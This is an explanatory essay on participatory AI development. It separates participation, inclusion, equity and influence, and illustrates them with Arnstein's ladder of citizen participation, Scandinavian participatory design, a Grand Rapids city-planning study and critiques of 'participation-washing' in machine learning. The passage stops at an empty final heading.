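# Participation, Inclusion and Equity in AI Development: Why They Differ and How to Judge Projects

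## What participation, inclusion, equity and influence mean

Participatory AI is an approach to building artificial intelligence in which people outside the development team, such as city residents, patients, workers or people claiming a benefit, help shape a system. They may do as little as answer one questionnaire or as much as serve for years on a governing board. Much of the interest in the approach comes from a belief that participation leads to inclusive and equitable AI. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field's history and practice, lists confusing participation with inclusion or equity among the risks of participatory AI.

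### The four terms

Participation means taking part in an activity that provides input to a decision about a system, whether or not the input changes the decision. Answering a survey and voting on a board both count, but leaving data behind does not. As Birhane and colleagues argue, people can only participate if they know they are participating, which rules out social media users whose posts end up in a training set without their knowledge.

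Inclusion means that the people concerned, especially those usually left out, can take part on workable terms and be heard. A meeting's time, its language and whether participants are paid for lost wages all affect inclusion, though authors disagree about how broadly to define the term.

Equity is the fair distribution of a system's benefits, burdens and errors, given that people start from unequal positions. For example, a benefits app that works equally well on every new phone still fails claimants who own an old one.

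Influence is the difference that participants' input makes to decisions, including whether to build the system. It is easily confused with consultation, in which decision-makers ask participants for their views but keep full control of the decision. Consultation can lead to influence if the decision-makers choose to take those views into account, but they don't have to.

The people with the most at stake in an AI system are often not its users. For example, a person flagged for investigation by a fraud-detection model may never see the software. "Affected people" means everyone whose life a system changes, while "stakeholders" also includes funders, staff and firms.

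A hypothetical case shows how participation, inclusion, equity and influence differ. A city housing department buys software that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency, but the software ranks damp too low, and damp is most common in the oldest blocks.

- The department calls a meeting on a Tuesday morning, in English, after signing the contract. Forty tenants come and fill in a form that nobody reads. This is participation and nothing else.
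- The department offers evening sessions with interpreters, childcare and a fee, and sends staff who are ready to listen. Nobody comes, perhaps because earlier consultations led nowhere. The terms were workable, so there is inclusion of a thin sort, but no participation and no influence.
- The chair of one tenants' association knows the director and persuades him to put lift failures at the top of the ranking. Her tower gains and the damp blocks wait longer. Influence needs at least one participant by definition, and here it has exactly one, with neither inclusion nor equity.
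- An engineer who has never met a tenant compares waiting times between blocks, finds the fault and corrects it. Repairs now follow need. The result is more equitable, and no tenant had any part in it.

### Where people can come in

Building and running an AI system involves a series of decisions, and people can take part in any of them. For the housing software they would look like this:

| Stage | What someone has to decide |
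|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Whether slow repairs call for software, or for more plumbers |
| Collecting and labelling data | Which past requests the model learns from, and who marks each one as urgent or not |
| Setting the objective | Whether "urgent" means danger to health, cost to the department or time already waited |
| Setting error thresholds | How high a score must be to trigger a same-day visit |
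| Designing the interface | What tenants and staff see, and how a tenant can challenge a ranking |
| Deploying | Which blocks go first, and whether staff may overrule the software |
| Withdrawing | What evidence of harm would end its use, and who can order that |

Setting an error threshold is a technical task that also involves a judgement about which mistakes to tolerate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests are truly urgent and that the model gives every request a score between 0 and 1. With the threshold at 0.8, the department might catch 60 of the urgent cases and make 20 needless trips. At 0.5, it might catch 90 and make 200 needless trips. The choice depends on how bad a missed gas leak is compared with a wasted visit, and a tenant and a finance officer may well weigh that differently.

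Early decisions also limit later ones. A tenant who joins at the interface stage can improve the complaint form but cannot reopen the decision to buy the software. The power to decide which questions are open is called agenda control, and people can have a good deal of say in how questions are answered without having any agenda control.

Evidence on when people participate in AI projects is mixed. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and recorded participation most often at problem formulation, evaluation and governance, and less often at model development or training. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, summarise an earlier review as finding that most participation came late, after developers had settled the core of the design. The findings may differ partly because the two sources counted different things. Mushkani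 included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions and left out user testing that lacked one, so his catalogue would have missed much weak, late involvement.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of influence comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) drew on three federal programmes: urban renewal, the anti-poverty programme and Model Cities. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, which tried to revive poor neighbourhoods and ran from 1966 to 1974 (von Hoffman). Anti-poverty law called for "maximum feasible participation", but officials and residents understood the phrase very differently. Arnstein wanted to replace such slogans with distinctions between levels of influence. According to the American Planning Association's *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen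 Participation*, she also wrote out of frustration with the federal government's resistance to changing its idea of participation.

Arnstein defined citizen participation as citizen power, so her "participation" is closer to influence as defined above. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over the final plan or programme.

She did not regard the bottom two as participation. The first, manipulation, means putting people on advisory committees to win their support. In one of her examples, residents sign a proposal for a neighbourhood service centre costing $2 million a year, then discover after it opens that it only refers them to the same queues at the same agencies across town. The second, therapy, treats the participants as the problem. A hospital doctor sent a Pennsylvania father's sick baby home with advice to feed it sugar water, and the baby died. When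 the father complained to his local anti-poverty board, it invited him to child-care sessions instead of investigating the hospital.

Rungs three to five are what Arnstein called tokenism. Informing is a one-way flow of information from officials to citizens. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds. Several black representatives objected that the plan put four in the white district and two in the black one. A city official replied with a long technical account of land costs, which most of the residents clearly did not follow, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see fairer options within the budget. The residents already participated a great deal, with almost all of them going to three to five meetings a week.

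Consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, means asking people for their opinions without assuring them that those opinions will count. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, many of the 300 residents present were angry that nobody had involved them in drafting a grant proposal. An official told them that being there was participation in planning, then took a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic. Arnstein also described a consultation that worked. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. A place on the ladder describes who holds the power to decide, but it does not settle whether people's input will change a particular decision.

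On the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder, placation, a few hand-picked poor people get seats on a board where the established majority can outvote them. Arnstein placed the vast majority of Model Cities programmes on that rung or lower.

Citizens gain real bargaining power at the sixth rung, partnership. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's application and then rewrote its section on participation. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and a rule that the city had to negotiate any disagreements with them before a plan could go to the city council. They also got more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own organisers and planners. Delegated power, the seventh rung, gives citizens more power than officials. Residents of the Hill neighbourhood in New Haven held eleven of twenty-one board seats and controlled $110,000 of a $117,000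 planning grant.

Citizen control, the top rung of Arnstein's ladder, means that residents govern a programme outright. Her examples include a farmers' marketing cooperative in Alabama whose elected board had two poor black farmers from each of ten counties. No Model City qualified, because the law gave the city council final approval. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because residents angrily demanded it.

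Arnstein's central claim, drawn from these cases, is that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". It lets the people in charge say that they considered every side while only some sides benefit, which preserves the status quo. The Providence playgrounds fit this claim exactly. Denver fits it less well, because residents there changed the plan even though they were on a low rung. Arnstein meant the typology to provoke, and she chose her examples to illustrate it, not to test it. She also acknowledged that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the "have-nots" were a single bloc.

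A high rung on Arnstein's ladder also doesn't show whether the participants represent the community or whether the programme has enough money. A staff study of Model Cities that Arnstein cites found that the residents who took part came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class and were unlikely to speak for the unemployed, the young or the very poor. This is a failure of inclusion, and giving the same people more seats would not fix it. Arnstein also took seriously the objection that residents might win control of a programme without getting enough money to make it succeed. Later authors have proposed other scales, but hers, which measures only influence, remains the usual starting point.

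### From Nordic unions to machine learning

Participation in the design of computer systems began with trade unions. In the early 1970s the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union to give its members more say over the systems being introduced in their workplaces. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, trace the field to this work, which led to a national agreement on unions' rights to take part in design and deployment decisions.

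A Swedish successor, DEMOS, ran from 1975 to 1980. At a locomotive repair shop, its researchers joined a dispute over how much time a new planning system allowed for each task. Together, the researchers and union members concluded that the underlying problem was the system's assumptions that the work needed little skill and that planning belonged to management alone. The union did its own study of production and used the results in bargaining. This is an example of agenda control, because the workers moved from disputing the system's time allowances to disputing its purpose.

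The best-known of these projects, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to 1986 and brought computer scientists together with newspaper and print workers. The designers learned too little from interviews, so they built cheap mock-ups and had workers act out their jobs with them. Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, writes that the project also published a list of what workers should require of new technology, which unions then used in negotiations. He stresses how unusual the setting was. Sweden's 1976 Codetermination Act gave employees a right to take part in company decisions, and the project relied on public money and on state-owned or sympathetic firms. Its researchers hoped to found a new Scandinavian model of technological development, but a lack of cooperation between unions prevented this.

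The Scandinavians had wanted workers to gain control over their work, but American companies involved users for commercial reasons. According to Birhane and colleagues, large corporations widely adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 80s to improve products and save time and money. Carmel, Whitaker and George (1992) give a narrower account in *Participatory Design versus Joint Application Design*. They wrote that participatory design was still in its infancy in North America, and that industry had instead taken up Joint Application Design, a method that began at IBM in the late 1970s. Its aim was to produce better software faster. Users attended a structured meeting under a trained facilitator and helped specify the system, while an executive sponsor defined the project's purpose.

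Asaro (2000), in *Transforming Society by Transforming Technology*, found that the two traditions converged on very similar practices. They still differed in how much power workers had. A workshop with cardboard mock-ups can look the same whether the workers are backed by a union agreement or have a manager who has already fixed the goals. Greenbaum (1991), in *A Design of Ones Own*, observed that American management usually hired the system developers and set their objectives, and that union membership had fallen below 17% by the end of the 1980s. She supported bringing participatory design to the United States, but warned that taking part in design might not lead to workplace democracy. Bansler and Kraft (1994) doubted that methods built for Scandinavian unions would have the same effects in the United States, where unions had been almost completely defeated.

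These movements had little influence on early AI research. When researchers began building systems that learn from large amounts of data, they needed many non-experts, mainly as labour. Birhane and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million images for training and testing image recognition. Its makers hired more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to filter and check the images. The workers' judgements went directly into the dataset, but their job did not include deciding what it should contain or how it should be used.

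Calls for a different sort of involvement grew as evidence built up of harm from AI in criminal justice, healthcare and hiring. In July 2020 the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, included a workshop on the subject. Its organisers, Kulynych, Madras and colleagues (2020), wrote in *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning* that designers typically have far more power over a system than the people it affects. They said they hoped to go beyond tools for participation towards "a redesign of power dynamics". They invited papers on topics ranging from ways of collecting people's preferences to tools for contesting a system's decisions without its owner's cooperation.

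Three years later, Delgado and colleagues named the trend in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They analysed recent research, interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, and noted that it was still hard to assess how much real agency any given approach gives participants. The growing size of AI systems adds a difficulty the Nordic unions did not face. Elmqvist and colleagues, who want to revive the Scandinavian tradition for AI, accept that no community process can realistically overcome the barriers of cost and scale to training the largest general-purpose models, some of which cost more than a billion dollars. They focus instead on the specialised systems that others build on those models.

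## Grand Rapids, Michigan: the city study that separated participation from inclusion

AI researchers cite a study of city planning for the difference between participation and inclusion. *Distinguishing Participation and Inclusion* (Quick and Feldman, 2011) examines how Grand Rapids, a Michigan city of about 194,000 people, involved the public in decisions on land, budgets and parks. Residents sometimes welcomed these efforts and at other times reacted with indifference or anger. Quick and Feldman concluded that such conflicts often arise because people treat participation and inclusion as the same thing.

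### Two definitions

Quick and Feldman use "participation" to mean efforts to increase public input on the content of policies and programmes. A highly participatory process invites many people, makes it easy to attend, aims for a cross-section of the public and uses their input to influence the decision. They use "inclusion" to mean continuously creating a community whose members work with officials on the process as well as the content. Members help decide what the problem is, how to go about solving it and what to take up next.

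Both definitions differ slightly from those given earlier. Quick and Feldman's "participation" includes some influence, and their "inclusion" includes a good deal of agenda control. They acknowledge that "inclusion" usually means involving marginalised groups, and say they are expanding the term. They class interpreters, childcare and convenient meeting times as participation practices, because these make the input more diverse. In the Grand Rapids study, then, an "inclusive" process is roughly one that officials and residents run together, and it may involve very few people. Writers on AI who cite the study have changed the meaning again.

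### Fourteen processes and four cases

Quick and Feldman drew on fieldwork that began in 1998. They used more than 100 interviews with 46 people, ten of whom they or their colleagues had spoken to at least six times. Fourteen of the 46 were city employees. Quick and Feldman classed the other 32 as members of the public, but that group included elected and appointed officials as well as residents, neighbourhood organisers and business representatives. Between 2001 and 2010 one or both of them made eleven visits to the city, watched public meetings, and read minutes, budgets and press coverage.

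They then placed 14 public processes on a chart, with participation on one axis and inclusion on the other. Several processes fell in each quarter of the chart, so some were high on one measure and low on the other. They compared one process from each quarter in detail, choosing cases that their interviewees considered exceptional and for which they had strong data.

| Process | Years | Participation | Inclusion |
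|---|---|---|---|
| Master Plan | 2001–02 | High | High |
| Budget survey | 2005 | High | Low |
| Citizen Budget Advisors | 2005–06 | Low | High |
| Indian Trails golf course | 2007 | Low | Low |

The Master Plan, which guides how the city uses its land, was the first in nearly four decades. Politicians and planners had written earlier versions behind closed doors. This time about 3,000 people took part, through more than 120 small meetings and a series of citywide forums that each drew 150 to 300. The mayor appointed a 31-member steering committee, which hired the consultants and decided how to proceed, while city staff advised. Residents kept asking what new buildings would look like under different land-use rules, so the planners proposed development guidelines and added a parallel set of discussions about them. The Grand Rapids Planning Commission's *City of Grand Rapids Master Plan 2002*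 (2002) was finished on time and within budget, and the elected city commission approved it easily. Hundreds of residents later helped rewrite the zoning rules that put it into effect.

The budget survey followed a financial crisis. In the year from July 2004, the city lost $30 million from its $120 million general fund and expected to cut another $11 million the year after. Senior managers felt they already knew the views of residents who came to meetings, and wanted to hear from "the silent majority". Early in 2005, a survey team telephoned 759 randomly selected households and asked whether the city should stop, reduce, maintain or increase funding for each of 42 services.

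Another 132 people came to four open meetings about the budget. They used remote controls to choose between pairs of services, such as community services or running the parks. The voting took up to 90 minutes, and the organisers allowed no discussion until it was over. People shouted that they couldn't choose between the options, and one man threw down his remote and refused to pick it up. The survey researchers ranked the services from the combined results, and the city managers looked for cuts at the bottom of the list. The city commission adopted the budget by five votes to two in May 2005. Neighbourhood groups, angry about the closure of public swimming pools among other things, held their own forums and persuaded the commission to reinstate the pools.

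That autumn, with another $11 million to cut, the city asked the survey's most vocal critics to become Citizen Budget Advisors. Twenty-one agreed. Their job was to advise the city manager on what to fund and how to involve the public, but they decided against further public outreach. They thought repeated discussion among themselves would lead to better decisions, and they checked ideas with their own contacts between meetings. They also dismissed the facilitator the city had appointed and chose their own chair.

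The Advisors soon gave up going through the budget line by line and instead asked what kind of city people wanted. One of them explained that they could have argued forever about which pool to close, but could answer whether the city's children should have a pool. Within four months they had condensed a three-inch binder of budget information into a ten-page report. It set out principles for this and later budgets, such as promoting social equity and taking a long-term view, and made suggestions on only a few specific items. City managers followed the report even where they disagreed with it, and laid off members of their own senior team. The commission passed the budget in June 2006, again by five votes to two, but with very little controversy.

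Nobody invited the public to help decide the future of Indian Trails, a cheap, city-owned golf course. Low-income and non-white golfers were more likely to use it than any other course in the area. Members of a mayoral commission on parks had heard rumours of a sale, but they dropped the subject after city staff assured them that the course could not be sold without a public vote. Three months after the parks group reported, a proposal to look for a buyer appeared on the city commission's agenda with less than 24 hours' notice. Commissioners barely discussed it before voting seven to nil to spend up to $100,000 on marketing the property.

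Furious residents responded with calls and emails. Quick and Feldman stop there, but The Golf Wire's *Golf Course Architect Chris Wilczynski Invigorates Grand Rapids ‘Muni’ Facility* (2016) adds that the city dropped the sale because of the protests and approved a $2.7 million renovation in 2015. Residents therefore gained a great deal of influence over the outcome of the process with the least participation and inclusion, by objecting from outside it.

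### Why 21 critics won more acceptance than 759 households

A random sample of 759 households should represent a city far better than 21 people who were already angry about the budget. Yet the Advisors' budget met much less opposition, even though the city's financial position had worsened. Quick and Feldman argue that people accepted the Advisors' process because it was more inclusive, in their sense of the word. They identify three features that the Advisors shared with the Master Plan and that the survey lacked:

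- Participants brought different kinds of knowledge to the problem. Residents working on the Master Plan described their neighbourhoods and their journeys to work, and planners turned this into visual displays that everyone could discuss. The survey reduced whatever people knew to a choice between fixed answers.
- Participants helped shape the process as well as the content, which the authors call coproduction. The city had asked the Advisors to oversee public engagement, and they decided to be the public engagement themselves.
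- The process stayed open over time. Organisers picked up unfinished business from earlier decisions and left room for later ones. The Advisors could not solve the long-term funding of parks in one budget, so the city set up the mayoral commission on parks, and several Advisors joined it.

Coproduction probably explains most of the difference between the two budgets. The Advisors could reject a question and ask a better one, while people at survey meetings could rank pools below parks but could not object to being asked to rank them. One neighbourhood organiser said that putting a service near the bottom felt like giving the city permission to cut it.

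Factors other than inclusion could have reduced the controversy. The people most likely to organise a protest in 2006 had helped write that year's budget guidelines. The city had already reopened the pools, which removed one of the main grievances. And a principle such as taking the long view upsets fewer people than a list of services to close. Comparing two budgets cannot separate the effects of these factors from those of inclusion.

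It is also unclear how most residents felt. Quick and Feldman judged satisfaction by the response to proposals at the city commission, the reaction in the local press and their interviews, all of which mostly capture the views of people already active in local politics. The managers had commissioned the telephone survey to reach everyone else, and Quick and Feldman report no evidence on whether the 759 households were unhappy with it. Their comparison shows that the Advisors won more acceptance among politically active residents, but not that the wider public preferred them.

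### Were the critics co-opted?

City officials picked the Advisors, and one manager said the city habitually brought its loudest critics "inside the tent". This sounds a lot like co-optation, which the sociologist Philip Selznick defined in 1949 as an organisation absorbing new people into its leadership to avert threats to its existence. Quick and Feldman discuss this definition and accept that inclusive processes may involve such co-optation, but they argue that it stabilises the community's way of working together, not the power of one organisation.

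They also deny that the city pacified the Advisors. Managers gave their critics better information, let them fire the facilitator, and followed recommendations they considered unwise or personally painful. The layoffs of senior managers are the best evidence, because officials who only wanted to appear to consult would hardly have dismissed their own colleagues.

Still, the managers could have ignored the advice they chose to follow, so the Advisors would rank low on Arnstein's ladder despite their considerable influence. Quick and Feldman would not call a process inclusive if it avoided or silenced disagreement, so their definition of inclusion rules out some forms of co-optation. But whether a particular group of critics has been co-opted is a question of fact, and in Grand Rapids the answer rests largely on interviews with the managers and the Advisors.

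### Diversity

Quick and Feldman say that readers may mistake their use of "inclusion" for a dismissal of demographic diversity. They argue that diversity depends on both participation and inclusion. Participation practices such as translation and help with transport bring in a wider range of people, and inclusive practices let those people's views change the problem and the process. They warn that participation practices without inclusive ones may be insufficient or even counterproductive. This is plausible, since people who overcome obstacles to attend a meeting have good reason to be resentful if nothing they say matters. But the four cases do not test this claim, and Quick and Feldman leave the question of how inclusion could make diversity matter more to future research.

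The study also gives little detail about who took part. It describes the Advisors as diverse in income, race, ethnicity, neighbourhood and opinion, based on interviews with four of them, but provides no figures. It gives no demographic breakdown of the 3,000 Master Plan participants either. A member of the plan's steering committee told the researchers in 2001 that the city had made a real effort but that many voices were still missing.

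The city kept better records when it replaced the plan two decades later. The new plan, the City of Grand Rapids' *Bridge to Our Future* (2024), involved more than 4,780 participants. The city paid trusted local people to reach groups that its usual outreach had overlooked, and it compared participants' backgrounds with census data. According to a press release about the draft (City of Grand Rapids, 2024), 24% of participants were Black, compared with 19% of the population, and 26% were Hispanic, compared with 16%. The participation figures are approximate because some people did not return the demographic forms.

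### The limits of one city

All the evidence comes from a single city where officials and residents already expected the public to be involved. One city manager served from 1988 to 2008, and his team had encouraged public input for more than a decade. The Advisors might have achieved much less in a city whose managers felt free to ignore their report.

A more serious problem is that Quick and Feldman selected processes that people in Grand Rapids already regarded as exceptional. One manager told them that the Master Plan had almost achieved "sainthood status", while critics condemned the Indian Trails vote as undemocratic. Quick and Feldman chose these cases partly because of how people felt about them, then used satisfaction as the outcome. A stronger test would have been to rate a larger set of processes for inclusion before anyone knew how the public would react. Inclusion and satisfaction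 also overlap, because they describe an inclusive process as one in which people feel included and their input matters, and people who feel that way are likely to be satisfied.

Quick and Feldman also knew the city's managers well. Their 2010 teaching case, *Inclusive Management*, puts students in the position of the Grand Rapids planning director. Long access to officials gave the research much of its detail, but it may also have made the researchers more inclined to accept managers' accounts of their own motives.

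A dispute elsewhere in the city shows how hard it is to rate a process. *Narrative Work in an Emergent Democratic Process* (Quick, 2010) follows an attempt to write a plan for Belknap, a mixed-income neighbourhood beside a fast-growing medical district. Residents feared that development would push out poorer households. The Planning Commission told a group of developers to work on a plan with the neighbourhood before asking for rezoning. The developers paid for the process, and their design consultants ran it.

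Over several months 128 people came to meetings, where they placed coloured dots on maps to show what they wanted built. The developers put supporters at each table, which some residents saw as rigging the vote. In June 2008 a resident who thought the organisers had not properly invited everyone brought about 30 angry neighbours to a meeting. They objected that the notices had not been in Spanish and that no people of colour were in the room. The meeting descended into shouting, and agreeing a plan took another 18 months.

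Quick rated this phase medium for participation and low for inclusion, and said that this was her own evaluation. The people involved disagreed about both. Some considered 128 participants and a series of open meetings ample participation, while others said that the organisers had failed to reach whole groups of residents. Some thought the developers had come with an open mind, while others thought they had fixed the agenda in advance. Quick found that most of the people involved were sincerely trying to do what they thought "neighbourhood participation" required. Belknap fits the theory, as another case in which low inclusion went with public anger. But the disagreement about it also suggests that a different researcher might have put some of the 14 processes in a different quarter of the chart.

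### Fair results

Quick and Feldman did not measure equity. They report that the Advisors recommended promoting social equity, but they did not trace whether later budgets moved money towards poorer residents. They also did not compare how the cuts affected different neighbourhoods, or examine who gained when the Master Plan changed what owners could build. A process could score highly on both participation and inclusion yet leave the poorest people worse off.

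Figures from outside the study show that Grand Rapids remained very unequal despite its reputation for engagement. *Grand Rapids ranks as one of the worst cities for inclusive recovery* (GRIID, 2018), an article on a local website, quotes an Urban Institute comparison of 274 US cities that ranked Grand Rapids 222nd for overall inclusion in 2000 and 267th in 2013. The Institute used "inclusion" to mean economic and racial outcomes, a third sense of the word that is closer to equity. In *How Grand Rapids, Michigan, Is Using Data To Advance Health Equity* (2019), Mayor Bliss wrote that almost 40% of the city's African American residents lived in poverty and that they were three times as likely as white residents to be unemployed.

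These figures show that the city's record on engagement isn't evidence that its residents were doing equally well. They don't show that public engagement failed. The city's ranking for economic health also fell between 2000 and 2013, and land-use plans and city budgets have little effect on wages. The gaps might have been wider without the Master Plan or the Advisors.

Grand Rapids has since made racial equity an explicit aim. According to the National League of Cities' *In Grand Rapids, Neighborhoods Are the Cornerstone of Racial Equity* (2019), the city launched a citywide effort after a state report on the economic effects of racial disparities. But its guidance to staff still conflates equity with participation. The City of Grand Rapids' *Community Engagement Guidebook* (2026) defines equity as using the city's influence to remove and prevent barriers created by injustice. It then lists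 ways for staff to put this into practice: building relationships, giving all groups the opportunity to participate and making city processes easier to understand. A department could do all of that without checking whether poorer neighbourhoods were getting their share of parks or road repairs.

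## The argument that AI projects confuse these aims

The Grand Rapids guidebook treats giving everyone a chance to take part as a way of achieving equity. Birhane and colleagues see a similar confusion in AI, where they write that people often conflate inclusion with participation. They also warn against conflating participation with equity. Such confusion lets a developer offer evidence of one as proof of another, for example by citing workshop attendance as proof that a system treats people fairly.

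### The argument in five steps

Birhane and colleagues give inclusion a single paragraph, and their points about equity are scattered through the paper. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A person can be included and never act. Someone can belong to a group, with every right to speak and vote in it, and never vote, write or do anything else. Inclusion therefore doesn't guarantee participation.
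2. Every invitation leaves someone out. The people it misses are typically the worst-off: those who struggle to read, have no time to look for ways to take part or don't know the right people. A project can have plenty of participants and still fail on inclusion.
3. Refusing can be a way of participating. Deliberate abstention, collective refusal, dissent and silent protest all count, so an empty room may mean that people have already given their answer.
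4. Participants can improve a system that goes on to harm people. With their help a team may produce a better dataset and a more accurate computer vision model. If a government then uses the model to target refugees, the refugees are worse off, however accurate it is. Participation therefore doesn't guarantee equity.
5. It follows that evidence of participation, inclusion or equity is not evidence of the other two, and a project has to show each one separately.

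Most of this argument is hard to dispute, because one possible counterexample is enough to prove that one thing doesn't guarantee another. The argument is also modest, since participation could still make fair results more likely. Finding out whether it does would require studies of actual programmes.

Birhane and colleagues rightly qualify the second step themselves, noting that some exclusion is necessary for people to speak safely. Benefit claimants, for instance, might talk more freely about a fraud-detection model if their caseworkers were not in the room.

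The third step is the weakest because it counts abstaining as participation, although the first step counts never voting as a failure to participate. The two differ only in purpose, which outsiders can rarely see. Birhane and colleagues mention older adults who chose not to join a project that used technology to reduce their isolation, and Māori speakers who kept recordings of their language from companies. The Māori speakers announced their refusal and gave reasons for it, whereas a claimant who deletes an invitation unread has not refused anything. If every unanswered invitation counted as a refusal, and therefore as participation, no project would ever lack participants.

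Refusal is best counted as participation only when people mean it as an answer and it reaches whoever is making the decision. The research institute Data & Society (2023) says that, for developers, participation can mean asking for people's insight or "heeding their refusal". People also need to be free to refuse. Birhane and colleagues suggest that organisers ask, among other questions, whether participants could decline or withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities.

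It is less certain how often AI projects make this mistake. Birhane and colleagues cite only Quick and Feldman, who studied city planning, for the claim that people "often" conflate inclusion with participation, and they do not count AI projects that got it wrong. Researchers' own writing shows some signs of the confusion. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024), a paper about people who connect data scientists with the public, repeats the warning about conflation. Just before that, it credits an earlier paper with calling for scrutiny of all forms of "inclusion", even those in which people merely become data points. The earlier paper had called those forms "participation". A single changed word proves little, although the writers who changed it knew about the problem.

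### Work, consultation and justice

The earlier paper, *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020), cautioned the field against "participation-washing". Sloane and colleagues had seen this in other fields, where, for example, aid agencies had used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes and urban designers had used it to legitimise unjust plans. They want the word "participation" to cover three kinds of involvement, whereas Birhane and colleagues worry that people use it too broadly.

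Participation as work includes everyone whose activity helps to make or run a system, whether or not they realise it. Some of these people label images or write the Wikipedia articles that developers use to train language models. Others solve the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots, or carry phones that supply data for Google Maps' traffic predictions. Some transcribe paper receipts by hand for apps that claim to use AI. Much of this work is unpaid, and many of the people doing it never agreed to it.

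Participation as consultation means short projects, such as a workshop or a design sprint, in which designers ask people for their views and then move on. Companies may find longer projects too expensive or worry about protecting their intellectual property. Sloane and colleagues add that when cities make workshops a condition of planning approval, the workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what they hear.

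Participation as justice means a long-term partnership with frequent contact and benefits for both sides. It includes design led by disabled people and resistance by people who expect a technology to harm them, such as a residents' association in Brooklyn. Sloane and colleagues write that it appears impossible to design genuinely just machine learning products in a corporate setting, but they still recommend that anyone who claims to be trying make a real and lasting commitment.

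A project can involve more than one of these three kinds of participation, because they describe different things rather than successive levels. Work describes what people contribute, consultation how briefly a developer engages with them, and justice the aims of the relationship. For example, a patients' panel that is paid to label scans and gives its views at two meetings would be both work and consultation.

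According to Sloane and colleagues, the crowd workers who checked the images in ImageNet, the collection described earlier, participate in every application built on it, and so do the photographers and web designers whose material ended up in it. Birhane and colleagues put "participation" in quotation marks when they discuss ImageNet, and say that effective participation should not be conflated with labour. But they aren't consistent, because an appendix to the same paper lists data labelling as one type of participation.

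The critics who relabelled labour as participation wanted to help the workers, though it sounds like something a company would do to improve its image. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) explained their reasoning in a longer version of the paper with the same title. They argue that calling data work participation draws attention to the imbalance of power between developers and everyone else, and helps to identify what developers owe. They want people to have a chance to consent or opt out, and fair pay for those who do the work.

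A company could use the label and ignore the obligations. It could announce that 49,000 people from 167 countries had participated in building its dataset, which would be accurate but would suggest that the workers had more control than they did. The workers have a claim to fair pay because they worked, whether or not they are called participants. Under the definition of participation given earlier, the crowd workers did participate, though with very little influence, while photographers who didn't know their pictures were in ImageNet did not.

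Data labellers can have more influence than this. Birhane and colleagues cite a project that hired young people who had once been involved with gangs to interpret gang-related Twitter posts. The researchers relied on these young people's expertise, so their judgement shaped the data in a way that the judgement of people filtering photographs does not. Still, they had a say over the labels but not necessarily over how the finished system was used.

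Sloane and colleagues also argue that participation loses its value as a product spreads. Developers may consult people early on in one place, then sell the product elsewhere without consulting anyone, because the business depends on adding customers at little extra cost. If tenants in one city helped decide which repairs a piece of software treats as urgent, their choices might suit their own tower blocks but make no sense in a city of old terraced houses, and the seller could still truthfully advertise that tenants had helped design it.

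### Two opposite meanings of "inclusion"

Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. Its *Methods for Inclusion* states that participation "is not the same thing as inclusion". This sounds identical to the conclusion of Birhane and colleagues, but the reasons for it are nearly the opposite.

The Partnership defines participation only as getting other people involved. The definition doesn't specify who they are, how long they stay or why they are there, so measures of participation tend to be headcounts. Inclusion is a more demanding type of participation, in which people from many backgrounds have the power to make decisions and organisers make special arrangements for those who could not otherwise take part. Birhane and colleagues think that a person can be included without participating, which is impossible under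 the Partnership's definition.

Applying the two definitions to the housing software from earlier gives different answers for the same tenants:

| Tenant | Birhane and colleagues | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the tenants' panel but never attends, writes or votes | Included but not participating | Neither |
| Fills in one survey and hears nothing more | Participating | Participating but not included |
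| Votes on a panel that shares control of the ranking | Both | Both |

The Partnership on AI's own work shows how hard its standard is to meet. In 2019 it was drafting ABOUT ML, a report on how to document machine learning systems, and wanted comments from people whom such projects seldom consult. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab arranged three panels in Seattle using Diverse Voices, a method that includes paying panelists for their time and expertise. The Partnership valued what it learned but acknowledged that the method could not guarantee that a finished technology would reflect the panels' comments. By the Partnership's definition, Diverse Voices offers participation but may fall short of inclusion.

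The organisation's definition of participation also varies. In *Making AI Inclusive*, another of its publications, Tina Park, a sociologist who worked on the same project, defines participation far more broadly as any direct or indirect contribution to an AI system, and counts all of it as labour. Someone whose old holiday photos ended up in a training set would be a participant in this sense, even though no developer had tried to involve them.

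Each definition has a practical drawback. If belonging to a group is enough for inclusion, a developer can include thousands of people by adding them to a mailing list. If inclusion requires decision-making power, we have no word for a well-run consultation where a wide range of people speak freely but the company overrules them. The definition used earlier falls between the two. It requires workable terms and a real hearing, but treats power separately, as a question of influence.

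Birhane and colleagues, the Partnership, and Quick and Feldman all distinguish getting people involved from something else they value, and none of them would accept a headcount as evidence of the latter. Nobody in this debate thinks that inviting people proves that anyone listened to them, or that having many participants guarantees fair results. They disagree about which of these things should be called "inclusion".

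### Is this only a dispute about words?

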